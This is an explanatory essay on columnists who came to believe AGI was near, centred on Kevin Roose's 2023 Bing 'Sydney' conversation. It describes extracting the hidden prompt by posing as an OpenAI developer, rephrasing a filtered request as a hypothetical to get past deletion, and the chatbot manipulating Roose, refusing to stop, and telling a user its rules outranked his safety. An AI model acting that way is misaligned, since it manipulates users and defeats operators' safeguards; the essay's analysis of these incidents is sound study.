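# Columnists' first-person accounts of coming to believe AGI is near, 2023–2025

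## What are these columns, and who wrote them?

Between 2023 and 2025, a handful of well-known American columnists wrote that they had come to believe artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close and that society was not ready for it. AGI usually means an AI system that can do almost any cognitive task a person can, though there is no agreed test for it. The columnists were writing mostly about large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing and is then trained further to answer questions or carry out tasks. They relied largely on personal experience, having talked with a chatbot for hours, given one a research task, or taken calls from people in AI laboratories and government.

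The most prominent columnists were Kevin Roose and Ezra Klein of The New York Times. Roose was a technology columnist there for a decade, and has since moved to The Atlantic and published a book on the race to build AGI. Klein writes for the paper's Opinion section and hosts an interview podcast. In her introduction to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025) with the technology critic Max Read, Camille Bromley grouped the two with Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, and Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker. In her view, all four were mainly calling on other progressive journalists and policymakers to pay attention. Nate Silver, the election forecaster, made a similar appeal in his newsletter in January 2025. David Brooks, a Times opinion columnist, had publicly wavered as early as July 2023.

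### What belongs to the genre

In each of these columns, a named columnist writes in the first person, reports that their belief about how close AGI is has changed or hardened, and offers personal experience as a reason. This use of personal experience distinguishes the columns from ordinary commentary on AI, which relies on published results that a reader could look up.

Klein's piece of 4 March 2025, "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", has all three. Most of it is an interview with Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, but Klein opens by saying what he now believes and who has been calling him. *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), in which another Times opinion columnist questions the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, falls outside this group because the forecast is the guest's. *If you're not worried about AI, time to take another look*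 (Dowd, 2025) misses more narrowly. Dowd is alarmed, but because of her interviews with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who expect advanced AI to destroy humanity, and not because of anything that happened to her.

The most famous example only partly fits the definition. In February 2023 Roose spent two hours with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which called itself Sydney and declared its love for him. The text survives in a credited reprint, The Irish Times' *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023). The experience changed Roose's mind about the biggest problem with such models, which he had thought was factual errors. He now worried more that they would learn to influence people. He ended with a feeling that AI had crossed a threshold, but he put no date on AGI. A strict reading of the definition would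 exclude the column, but that would be unreasonable, since it follows the same pattern as the later ones and Roose wrote one of those too.

Brooks is an awkward case for a different reason, because his doubts weakened but he hardly converted. After a phone call with Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had lost his own confidence that machines would stay far behind people, Brooks told readers that he still thought of AI as a tool with firm limits, but much less fervently than a week before. Even that change may not have lasted. A year later, in *Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn't*, Brooks (2024) wrote that the AI "mind" lacks understanding, consciousness and agency. Such columns record what their authors believed in the week of writing, and readers seldom learn whether the belief lasted.

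### News side, opinion side, newsletter

Roose and Klein were both columnists at the Times, but Roose wrote for the newsroom and Klein for Opinion. The Times, like most large American papers, keeps the two separate.

The Spokesman-Review, a daily in Washington State, says reporters writing a news story should try to convey the issue from all perspectives and use more sources the more controversial the topic is. It defines a news columnist as someone the newsroom pays to share opinions on the news. A news columnist can therefore make judgments that a reporter can't, but still follows the habits of the newsroom, as Roose did in his Bing column. He interviewed Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and printed his explanation that the length and range of the chat may have contributed to the odd replies. The Times put the full transcript online, and Roose admitted that he had deliberately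 pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone.

Opinion columnists argue for a view, but they are supposed to meet the same standards of accuracy as news reporters. In a staff email that Vice quoted, the top editors of The New York Times said news and opinion journalism have separate missions but share standards of accuracy, fairness and integrity. The paper's ethics guidelines also cover both the news and editorial departments. Opinion writers usually don't have to give every side its due. Some also report. Kathleen Kingsbury, who runs the Times's opinion section, told Columbia Journalism Review that reporting sets its columnists apart from pundits, and Klein's interviews are a form of reporting. But in March 2025 he didn't name most of the people whose expectations he passed on, so readers could check what Buchanan said but had to take Klein's word for the rest.

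A newsletter writer works without such a department. Readers pay the writer directly, and together they settle the standard of evidence. Newton, for example, reports in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, which Mind Matters (2024) dates to 5 December 2024, that his readers had asked him to avoid predictions, report what was actually happening, and be specific with his terms. Commercial pressure often works against such requests. An interviewer for Silver's newsletter observed in *Why does everyone hate data centers?* that Substack, which hosts the newsletter, tends to reward quick "takes" more than reporting.

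These labels are a poor guide to how much evidence a given piece contains. Newton's post has more in it that a stranger could verify than Klein's introduction does. He lists ten things that people had done with AI in 2024, from detecting tuberculosis in the sound of a patient's voice to piecing together fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh. He also wrote to Gary Marcus, the best-known critic of the technology, and printed his replies. (Whether such a list bears on AGI is another matter. It is good evidence that the technology is useful and weak evidence that human-level AI is near.)

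A column's subject also doesn't show whether its writer works in news or opinion. When the Times moved Farhad Manjoo from news to Opinion, Hmm Daily (2018) remarked that Manjoo would still be writing commentary about technology, only in a different section. A 2020 Nieman Lab headline reads *Journalists know news and opinion are separate, but readers often can't tell*. In a Media Insight Project survey cited by Poynter (2021), only 43% of respondents could easily sort news from opinion in online-only news or social media. So when a technology columnist and an opinion columnist at one paper announced within weeks of each other that AGI was coming, many readers probably took both pieces for the paper's reporting.

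### What the columnists meant by AGI

The definition of AGI shifts even within a single episode of Klein's podcast. The show's summary, in Podknife's listing of *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), describes a system that can beat humans at almost any cognitive task. Buchanan, the guest, calls it "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do". A machine that did these tasks only passably would meet Buchanan's definition but not the summary's. Bromley, in Columbia Journalism Review, defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at any cognitive task, with no "almost", which would be far harder to build. Newton avoided the problem by defining only "AI", by which he meant generative AI and the language models behind it. When he looked further ahead, he wrote of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability.

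The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, is quoted in Business Standard as defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition refers to paid work instead of cognitive tasks. Unlike the podcast definitions, it also requires the system to work without a person directing each step. A chatbot that could answer any question but do nothing unprompted might meet Buchanan's definition but would not meet the charter's.

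OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its main investor at the time, had an even stranger definition. The technology publication The Information reported on documents in which AGI arrives when OpenAI has systems with the "capability" to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Max Read, who discussed the report in his newsletter in March 2025, called this one of the only verifiable definitions. That overstates how verifiable it is, because the documents left the declaration to the "reasonable discretion" of OpenAI's board. Profit is also a bad proxy for generality, because a narrow product that everyone buys could earn $100 billion, while a system able to do anything might earn much less if five rivals sold the same thing.

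| Whose definition | What the system must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, on Klein's podcast | Almost any cognitive task a human can do | How well, and with how much supervision |
| The podcast's own summary | Beat humans at almost any cognitive task | Which humans: average people or experts |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Who measures "most" |
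| The Microsoft contract, as reported | Be capable of generating about $100 billion in profits | Whether the system is general at all |

Read wants journalists to drop the term. The columns are harder to judge because the same forecast can come true under one of these definitions and fail under another. The companies have not settled on a definition since. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that future observers might see the model as the arrival of AGI, but Business Standard noted that the company made no such formal claim in its launch materials.

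### The releases behind the columns

The columnists were reacting to products, and five releases matter most.

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later defended the decision, in remarks that City Journal relays, as a way of giving people time to reckon with what was coming.
- February 2023: Microsoft presents a new version of Bing with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Altman spoke at the company's event on 7 February, according to Mollman (2023) in Fortune.
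- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable language model, and a further round of columns follows.
- Late 2024: the first reasoning models appear. These are language models that work through intermediate steps before they answer.
- February 2025: OpenAI launches Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a long report with sources.

The columns came out soon after these dates. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *NYT’s Kevin Roose receives disturbing chat from Bing ChatGPT; Microsoft announces changes* (2023) dates Roose's Bing column to 16 February, nine days after Microsoft's event. Newton published in the week that OpenAI began charging $200 a month for access to o1 pro, then its most powerful reasoning model. Klein's interview with Buchanan, in which Klein said he had tried Deep Research, came out about a month after that product's release. Columnists need a news peg, which explains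 some of this timing. Still, they formed, or at least announced, their views when a product was new and few people had had time to find its faults. Brooks is an exception, since a podcast prompted his column.

Roose was already urging Times readers to take both the potential and the risks of AI seriously in *We need to talk about how good A.I. is getting* (2022), published before ChatGPT's release. His 2025 column is better described as a strengthening of his beliefs than as a change in them.

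### One newspaper, and a small circle

Most of the best-known examples come from the Times. Read told Columbia Journalism Review that the paper had been a huge driver of the latest cycle of AI hype, and that the most prominent technology columnists at the country's biggest papers were plainly not sceptics. Other outlets published related pieces. *15 Observations About Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter essay in Persuasion, lists its writer's personal uses of AI in reply to friends who thought it was all hype. The uses include finding dim sum, translating articles into French and German, and learning poker.

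But these columnists are more closely connected than the list of names suggests. Newton and Roose hosted a Times podcast together, and in late 2024 they spent a weekend at the same AI conference in Berkeley, where Newton got his contrast between critics inside and outside the industry. As late as February 2026, a columnist at The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) who warned of mass job losses from AI recommended that readers who wanted to know more listen to Kevin Roose.

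These columns show that a few influential people, several of whom knew one another and wrote for much the same readers, came to similar views at similar times. Their accounts are therefore not independent evidence, and they don't show that the press as a whole changed its mind. There is also a selection effect, because a columnist who tries a chatbot and doesn't change his mind has much less to write about. The table lists the most visible cases and is not a representative sample of columnists.

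| Author | Outlet | Date | Kind of evidence | Central claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Roose | The New York Times, news side | 16 February 2023 | A two-hour conversation with Bing's chatbot | Chatbots' influence on people is a bigger worry than their factual errors |
| David Brooks | The New York Times, Opinion | 13 July 2023 | A phone call with Douglas Hofstadter | The case for firm limits on AI is weaker than he had thought |
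| Casey Newton | Platformer, newsletter | 5 December 2024 | A conference and a file of real uses | AI is "real and dangerous", and sceptics underrate it |
| Nate Silver | Silver Bulletin, newsletter | January 2025 | What politicians and intellectuals on the left had said in public | The left is failing to take AI seriously |
| Ezra Klein | The New York Times, Opinion | 4 March 2025 | Calls from insiders and his own trial of Deep Research | AGI is probably two or three years off, and government is unprepared |
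| Kevin Roose | The New York Times, news side | March 2025 | Contact with people in the AI industry | Most people underestimate what is happening in AI |

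## What happened in Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing's chatbot, and what does it show?

Roose's Bing column is the easiest of these accounts to check, because the Times published the conversation alongside it. The transcript is about 10,000 words long and includes some sixty messages from Roose. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, reprinted it with a commentary for the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The conversation becomes strange more slowly than the column suggests, and Roose does much to steer it that way.

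### The conversation in order

Roose talked to the chatbot on the evening of Valentine's Day. He told Derek Thompson (2023), in a podcast interview for The Ringer, that he had been seeing screenshots from people who were testing its limits. He asked for its internal code name, guessed "Sydney" (which was already public) and asked to see its rules. The chatbot declined. He then asked how it felt about the rules, what ability it would like to have and what stressed it out. Its answers were cheerful and rather sugary. It said that it didn't want to change any of the rules and that it would like to see the Northern Lights. When Roose pressed it about stress, it said that harmful requests made it "feel sad and angry".

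In his fifteenth message, Roose introduced the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of ourselves that we repress, and asked what the chatbot's was like. The chatbot summarised some search results about Jung and wrote that it didn't think it had anything to hide: "I'm just a chat mode." A few lines later it wrote that maybe it did have a shadow self. Roose asked it to "tap into that feeling" and be "as unfiltered as possible". Its reply began with a disclaimer that this was "not the real me" and "just an experiment". It then wrote the lines that made the conversation famous, about being tired of its rules and wanting to be free, powerful and alive.

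Roose praised the chatbot's honesty, asked it to stay in the shadow self a little longer, and asked what destructive acts might appeal to that self. The chatbot began a list, but a safety filter deleted it. Roose rephrased the question as a hypothetical, adding that an answer would break no rules, and this time the list stayed up. It included deleting the data on Bing's servers, spreading malware and propaganda, bullying people from fake accounts, and manipulating users into illegal acts. He asked for something darker. The filter deleted that answer too, so Roose's bracketed note is the only record of the most alarming items, which were making a deadly virus, getting people to argue until they killed each other, and stealing nuclear codes.

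The chatbot asked to change the subject. Roose urged it, "as a friend", to keep going, and it called him pushy and manipulative and told him to leave it alone. He apologised and asked if they could be friends. The conversation moved to the lighter topic of who had built the chatbot, and it came up with three engineers named Alice, Bob and Carol, with surnames and funny stories. When Roose couldn't find them on the companies' websites, it replied that those weren't their real names. Roose suggested that the engineers were scared it would become "too powerful and betray them", and its next reply repeated the idea almost word for word.

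The chatbot declared its love for Roose after more than forty messages. Roose had told it that he trusted and liked it, and it said the same to him and offered him a question, a secret or a hug. He asked for a secret, "something you've never told anyone". After a long build-up, it replied that it was Sydney, not Bing, and that it was in love with him.

Roose said he didn't believe it. He asked about the chatbot's new job at Bing, asked outright to change the topic, and then tried films and programming languages, but the chatbot brought every answer back to love. When he mentioned that he was married, it replied that he didn't love his spouse, and when he mentioned their Valentine's dinner, it called the dinner boring. It gave ordinary search help only when he asked about buying a rake, offering several paragraphs of sensible advice on handles and tines. The chatbot then asked if he wanted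 to talk about something else. Roose said he had the feeling that it did, and it started talking about love again.

### What Roose made of it

Roose's column, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, is mostly fair to the transcript. He told readers that the chatbot was describing what it would think *if* it had a shadow self. But he left out its disclaimer that this was not the real Sydney, and the Times dropped the "if" when it published the transcript as *Bing's A.I. Chat*, with "I Want to Be Alive" in the headline. Roose also wrote that the declaration of love came "out of nowhere". That is hard to defend, since he had just offered the chatbot friendship, said he liked and trusted it, and then asked it for a secret. But he hadn't asked for love, and in the hour that followed he did little to encourage the chatbot except keep replying.

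The column has more caveats than its reputation suggests. Roose admitted that he had pushed the system. He wrote that he knew these models predict the next words in a sequence, that Sydney was not sentient, and that it could talk about hacking and viruses but not act on what it said. He expected most people to use Bing for homework and shopping. He suggested that the model might have drawn on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or that his dark questions might have set the tone for its replies. Engineers later gave similar explanations.

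His worry about influence went as far as chatbots talking people into harmful acts, and perhaps one day carrying out dangerous acts themselves. AGI comes up only in the transcript, in the chatbot's praise of Sam Altman. The worry about persuasion doesn't depend on the software being conscious, or even very clever. If a program can imitate a manipulative suitor well enough, some people may fall for it. But this conversation is thin evidence that they will, because the one person on the receiving end was unmoved. He told the chatbot that he wasn't in love with it and went on to ask about rakes. (He did sleep badly.)

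### Why a language model writes like this

In a blog post that Mollman quoted in Fortune that week, OpenAI described how it builds such systems. Its engineers first train a model to predict what comes next in a huge collection of text, such as completing "instead of turning left, she turned ___". To do this well across billions of sentences, a model has to learn the patterns of many kinds of writing. Internet text contains plenty of arguments, confessions, unwanted declarations of love, and stories about machines that turn on their makers. Human reviewers then adjust the model's behaviour according to written guidelines.

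What the finished model does can be put in one line. If c is all the text in front of it and w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are the words of a possible reply, then

P(reply | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × P(w₃ | c, w₁, w₂) × …

The model picks each word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The formula has no term for whether the reply is true or whether anyone means it. Everything distinctive about how Sydney sounded therefore had to come from the training or from c.

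Microsoft wrote a set of hidden instructions that the system received before each conversation. Several users had extracted them, including the student Marvin von Hagen, who posed as a developer at OpenAI. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, printed the instructions in *Bing* (2023). They describe a character named Sydney whose replies should be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". Willison thought they were probably genuine because different people had obtained nearly the same text by different methods.

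Such rules make some replies more likely, but they don't guarantee that a chatbot will comply. For example, McGregor told ChatGPT never to answer him with the phrase "two bits", and it agreed. When he then typed "Shave and a haircut...", the start of an old musical joke, it answered "two bits". Similarly, Bing's chatbot broke its rule against disclosing its code name as soon as Roose guessed the name, because people usually react when someone guesses their secret.

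The rest of c was the conversation itself. It included both Roose's messages and the chatbot's replies, so the model was always continuing a text it had partly written. McGregor compares this to improvised comedy, in which actors accept what their partner has just invented and add to it. By the time Roose asked about destructive acts, the text already contained a lonely machine confiding in a sympathetic stranger, so the natural continuation was more of the same. The chatbot sometimes echoed Roose's wording, as when he promised that he was not in love with it and it promised him that he was.

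Repetition also helps to explain why the chatbot got stuck. It ended reply after reply by asking whether Roose believed it, trusted it and liked it, and each repetition made the next one more probable. The filter may have pushed the chatbot the other way, toward changing the subject. McGregor presumes that the filter's refusals also went into the text, which would explain why the chatbot, right after a deletion, wrote that it felt uncomfortable and wanted to talk about something nicer. As Roose kept writing, the refusals made up less and less of the text.

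It is less clear why ChatGPT, built by much the same method, had produced nothing like this in nearly three months of public use. Willison suspected that Microsoft had skipped the stage in which people compare a model's replies and engineers train it towards the better ones, and had relied on written instructions instead. A few days later, Willison (2023) passed on a similar theory from Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who thought OpenAI might have been unwilling to share its years of user feedback. Both were guessing from outside the companies. Willison also wondered whether the instructions had dropped out of the context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take in at once. The exchange about the rake doesn't fit that idea very well, because it came near the end of the conversation and the chatbot was still searching the web and summarising what it found, much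 as its instructions required. It might have learned to do that in training, though.

McGregor goes too far when he writes that the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of human speech on the internet can explain every response in the log. Those statistics would explain any response. His account shows why a system like this can act like a jealous lover without feeling anything, but not why it acted that way with Roose and like a sulky pedant with other users. Kevin Scott of Microsoft told Roose that he didn't know why either.

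### Other people's conversations

Other people saw this too, some of them before Roose. The reports from before his column are better evidence than the later ones, because the chatbot could search the web and soon began to find articles about itself.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, described telling Sydney that it was a bad assistant, to which it responded by asking why he was a bad researcher. He started a new session, sympathised with it, and got it to invent an AI that was its opposite in every way. This character, Venom, said unkind things about Kevin Liu, the user who had revealed the name Sydney, and Futurism reported that further personas named Fury and Riley followed. Marginal Revolution's *From Bing to Sydney* (2023) excerpts a passage in which Thompson wrote that the entire focus on facts, including his own the day before, was "missing the point".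 Roose changed his mind in the same way at about the same time, and quoted Thompson in his column.

Thompson's session shows that someone else could get the same effect, but he used much the same trick, asking a polite character to imagine its opposite. The cases Willison collected on 15 February, the day before Roose's column appeared, are harder to attribute to the user. One person only asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot insisted that it was still 2022 and the film wasn't out yet, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and finally demanded an apology. Another user asked whether it remembered their last conversation. When it failed to retrieve one and the user asked how that felt, it wrote at length about being sad and scared.

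Von Hagen asked the chatbot for its honest opinion of him, and whether protecting its rules was more important than not harming him. It looked him up, found his posts about its leaked instructions, and replied that its rules came first, though it would not harm him unless he harmed it first. The reply begins "Hello, this is Bing", a greeting that the instructions reserve for the start of a conversation. So a loaded question and some search results about a hostile user were apparently enough to produce this reply without a very long chat.

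After the column came out, a Washington Post reporter interviewed the chatbot without mentioning any shadow self. In The Washington Post's *The new Bing told our reporter it ‘can feel or think things’* (2023), the chatbot refused a request to speak as if it had no rules, though it had not refused Roose. But when the reporter revealed his profession and asked how that made it feel, it said it felt betrayed and angry. It also complained that Roose had published a private conversation, as if it remembered one, but it had just searched the web for his name. The Post pointed out that questions that treat an AI as human draw humanlike answers, and nearly all of this reporter's questions treated the chatbot that way.

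### A performance or a failure?

Pirate Wires, a technology publication that is often hostile to the mainstream press, makes the bluntest case against Roose. It argues that he wanted a scary robot story and typed until he got one, so "Bing worked", and that Sydney was a mirror in which he was making faces at himself. Much of this is right. The chatbot listed destructive acts because Roose asked it to, and he raised the idea that engineers fear a powerful AI before the chatbot did. Some of the technical detail is imprecise. Pirate Wires describes the chatbot as "googling itself" to find out what stresses it, but a language model can write such an answer without searching for anything. Pirate Wires also complains that Roose never explained how the system worked, but he did so in his column.

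The mirror theory doesn't explain the second hour of the conversation well. Pirate Wires says only that Roose "somehow" set off the love talk, and it speculates about a fail-safe for users who seem depressed. After the love talk began, Roose asked for the opposite of what he got. Bing also broke Microsoft's own instructions, which called for replies that were positive and not controversial or off-topic, by repeatedly telling Roose, who was married, that he didn't love his wife.

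Scott defended Microsoft by telling Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", and Roose told Derek Thompson that the company was "clearly surprised" when he described the conversation before publishing. But Roose discovered them in one evening, just by typing to the chatbot, and there had been an earlier warning. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a post of 23 November 2022 on Microsoft's support forum. In it, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained that a chatbot named Sydney had become rude and, when warned that it would be reported, had replied that no one would listen. Fortune couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that it had tested an earlier chat feature under that name in India, beginning in late 2020. Gary Marcus wrote that he first took the post for a hoax and then decided it wasn't one.

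Microsoft had reason to look more closely at the chatbot before releasing it, but it would be unfair to say that it knew what it was releasing, since one forum post is easy to overlook and the earlier feature ran on older models. One can accept nearly all of Pirate Wires's argument about mirrors and still think Microsoft was careless. The chatbot's imitation of an obsessive lover is weak evidence about whether machines are becoming intelligent, but it can still be a serious fault in a product meant for the public.

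| Claim | What the transcript contains | Does the transcript support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot wanted to be free, alive or human | Lines to that effect, written after Roose asked it to imagine a shadow self | No |
| It revealed secrets about itself | Invented engineers, and a claim to run on OpenAI's Codex when it ran on an early GPT-4 | No |
| The safety filter was weak | Three answers deleted only after Roose had seen them, one of which he largely recovered by rephrasing | Yes |
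| It ignored clear requests to stop | Four failed attempts to move off the subject of love | Yes |
| Such systems can sway people | Manipulative writing aimed at a user who was not persuaded | Only that they can produce the writing |
| AGI is close | Fluent conversation, with no test of general ability | No |

### What Microsoft did

Microsoft first explained the chatbot's behaviour on 15 February, before the column appeared. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week of testing, the Bing team reported that 71% of ratings on its AI answers were positive, and that people were using the chat for "social entertainment", which the team had not fully foreseen. The team wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone that Microsoft hadn't intended. This happened, the team said, because long chats could confuse the model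 about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person asking, which is also the mirror theory's explanation.

Two days later, Microsoft announced in a second post that it was limiting chats to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, and said that only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. Under this limit, Roose would have got only as far as asking to see the chatbot's rules. Willison found that Bing now politely refused to continue when asked about itself. The cap shortened conversations but did nothing about loaded questions like von Hagen's, and it was unpopular. In its next update, Microsoft blamed "a handful of cases" and conceded that internal testing would not typically turn up such long sessions, a weaker claim than Scott's "impossible".

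Microsoft soon began raising the limit, to six exchanges per session and 60 per day (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*) and later to 15 per session and 150 per day (Windows Central, *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*). Under the 15-exchange limit, Roose's conversation would have ended after the chatbot's first answer about its shadow self.

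### Roose's second thoughts

A year later, in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, Roose called the column probably the most consequential thing he would ever write. It had come up in congressional hearings, and someone had named a craft beer after it. He believed it had changed the course of AI development. Microsoft had given Bing what he called "a lobotomy", and other companies had stripped their chatbots of anything like a strong personality.

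Roose thought Microsoft had been right to pull Sydney back, and he didn't want it to return. But he regretted the strength of the backlash. He thought chatbots had become dull and refused too many requests, and he wanted companies to "unleash" them a little without removing the guardrails. He had feared, roughly, that chatbots would seduce users en masse. He observed that they weren't doing so, but he didn't reconsider whether his fear had been well founded.

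The column's effect is hard to judge. Microsoft limited conversation lengths within a day, but it had already told Roose that it might do so, and other users' screenshots were circulating widely by then. Roose's evidence about the rest of the industry was partly hearsay, such as a report that engineers at one company had made it a top priority to keep their chatbot from breaking up his marriage. He also gave reasons why companies would have wanted bland chatbots anyway: their corporate customers dislike risk, and the companies fear regulators and lawsuits.

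In August 2024, Roose published another column, *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?*, which Gwern lists in *'Bing Sydney AI' directory*. Chatbots had picked up information about him by then, and he was trying to repair what he called his "tainted reputation" with them. This time he was the one looking for ways to influence the chatbots.

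## What did columnists conclude around the release of GPT-4?

Roose had worried that chatbots would learn to manipulate people. Over the next six weeks, three other columnists wrote about a much larger concern, that AI was moving too fast for society to cope with. Klein published "This Changes Everything" on 12 March 2023, two days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Thomas Friedman, who writes on foreign affairs for the Times, followed on 21 March, and Peggy Noonan of The Wall Street Journal at the end of the month. Of the three, only Friedman described watching GPT-4 at work.

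### Klein's argument

Klein (2023), in *This Changes Everything*, starts with a remark by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that AI is more profound than electricity or fire. Klein asks readers to spend a few minutes supposing that Pichai is right. He thinks their habit of expecting tomorrow to be like today stops them from doing so. He concedes that this expectation is almost always correct, but he thinks people could usually foresee what the world would be like in ten or twenty years and no longer can.

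Klein compares the moment to the early weeks of Covid, when lockdowns were clearly coming but anyone who told their family to stock up on toilet paper sounded like a loon. The comparison captures the feeling well but is weaker as evidence, because epidemiologists could count cases and estimate how fast they were doubling. Klein writes that the "improvement curve" is the hardest thing to appreciate about AI, but he gives no measurement of it.

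He bases his view of the speed of change on Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center. Christiano wrote in 2022 that people overestimate how long AI will take to go from a "large impact on the world" to an "unrecognizably transformed world". He thought this would more likely take years than decades, and might take months. Those estimates start from when AI is already having a large impact, and Christiano doesn't say in the quotation when that will be. Readers could easily mistake them for a forecast that the transformation was only months or years away.

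Christiano has since become much more specific. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Two months later, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quoted a stronger warning from him. By then on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, he saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones called the idea of an overthrow that soon an outlier, even among the people who fear AI most.

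Klein's first-person account in the column is about the people working on AI. He had moved to the Bay Area in 2018 and tried to spend time with them regularly. He found a community with "an altered sense of time and consequence", whose members talked freely about the possibility that their work would end in calamity. He kept asking them why they did it. After a few pushes, many of them said they felt a responsibility to usher a new form of intelligence into the world, which sounded to Klein like the AI's point of view. He borrowed an image from Ross Douthat to compare them to people casting spells with no idea what would come through the portal.

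Klein doesn't name these people or say how many there were, but he reports only that people building AI think it may be very dangerous. A reader can believe that without sharing their fear.

He also raises the objection that "these people are nuts", recalling that cryptocurrency's most fervent believers were also the people closest to the code. He answers that crypto was always a story about an unlikely future, whereas AI already does remarkable things. His examples include a system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that predicts the shapes of proteins, and a woman who left her boyfriend after downloading the companion chatbot Replika. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI is useless, but it doesn't do much to counter the suspicion that insiders misjudge where AI is heading, because a technology can be very useful and still fall far short of what its builders expect. The protein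 system is also a specialised tool, so its success is weak evidence about general intelligence.

Klein then writes that people understand very little about these systems. He can outline how a language model works, but when he looks for the specifics, "the picture dissolves into computational static". He quotes the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn, who says a printout of everything a network does between input and output would contain billions of arithmetic operations, which nobody could understand as an explanation. This helps explain why the people he met couldn't inspect their work and reassure him. But engineers can test a system they can't explain, so opacity is a better reason for caution than for expecting disaster.

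The last step in Klein's argument is that companies and countries are racing, and because each assumes the others will push on, anyone who suggests slowing down seems childish. He concludes that humanity must either adapt faster or make a "collective, enforceable decision" to slow AI down, and that even both might not be enough. He leaves out a third possibility, that progress slows by itself. He had written earlier that developers might hit a wall, but only to ask what happens if they don't.

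He was also vague about how to slow AI down. Later in 2023, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, he said he would do it by forcing AI to be better. Congress could require companies to meet a standard before they release a product. He thought that requiring them to explain how their systems work would rule out the major systems of the day. This proposal is more useful than the column's and follows directly from his complaint about opacity.

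On 19 March, with GPT-4 five days old, Klein released an audio commentary, *My View on A.I.*, on his podcast. In the show notes he called the new model's abilities stunning and in some cases chilling. He had "come to believe" that society was in a "potentially brief interregnum" before change became far faster than was safe. This is as plain a statement of belief as he made that spring, and it concerns the pace of change. He put no date on AGI. (His recommended listening included an interview with the sceptic Gary Marcus.)

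### The 10% figure

Klein reported in his column that AI experts gave a median answer of 10% when asked about the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. He asked readers whether they would work on a technology they thought had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity.

The number comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts is a research project led by Katja Grace. Klein also quotes Grace mocking the idea that coordinating a slowdown is harder than building a god. He identifies her as an AI safety researcher but doesn't tell readers that she helped run the survey.

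Grace's team contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. By early August 2022, 738 of them (17%) had replied, some only in part. Each person saw a random selection of the questions, and by one count only 162 people gave an estimate for the question Klein quoted.

That question asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Klein reproduced the wording accurately, but his later phrase "wiping out humanity" left out disempowerment, which could mean that people survive under the permanent control of machines.

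A different group of respondents got a broader question, about future AI advances causing the same outcome for any reason. Their median was 5%. This is backwards, since every case of losing control of AI is also a case of AI advances causing the harm. AI Impacts offers two explanations. One is noise. The other is that a specific story can feel more likely than a general one, even though it can't be. Noise is plausible with so few answers. For a random sample of n people, the true median lies, with 95% confidence, roughly between these percentiles of the answers:

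50 ± 98/√n

With 162 answers, the range runs from about the 42nd to the 58th percentile. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so a range that wide could well include both 5% and 10%.

Klein left out the same researchers' views on timing. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2059, 37 years after the survey. The survey defined this as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is more demanding than most definitions of AGI. The median respondent saw only a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of such machines arriving, but an 80% chance within thirty. So the survey supports Klein's claim that many AI researchers take catastrophe seriously, but it doesn't support Christiano's view of how fast change would come.

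Critics have suspected that worried people were more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that each extinction question got few answers because respondents were randomly assigned to questions, and that in 2023 an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The invitation also didn't mention risk, and respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

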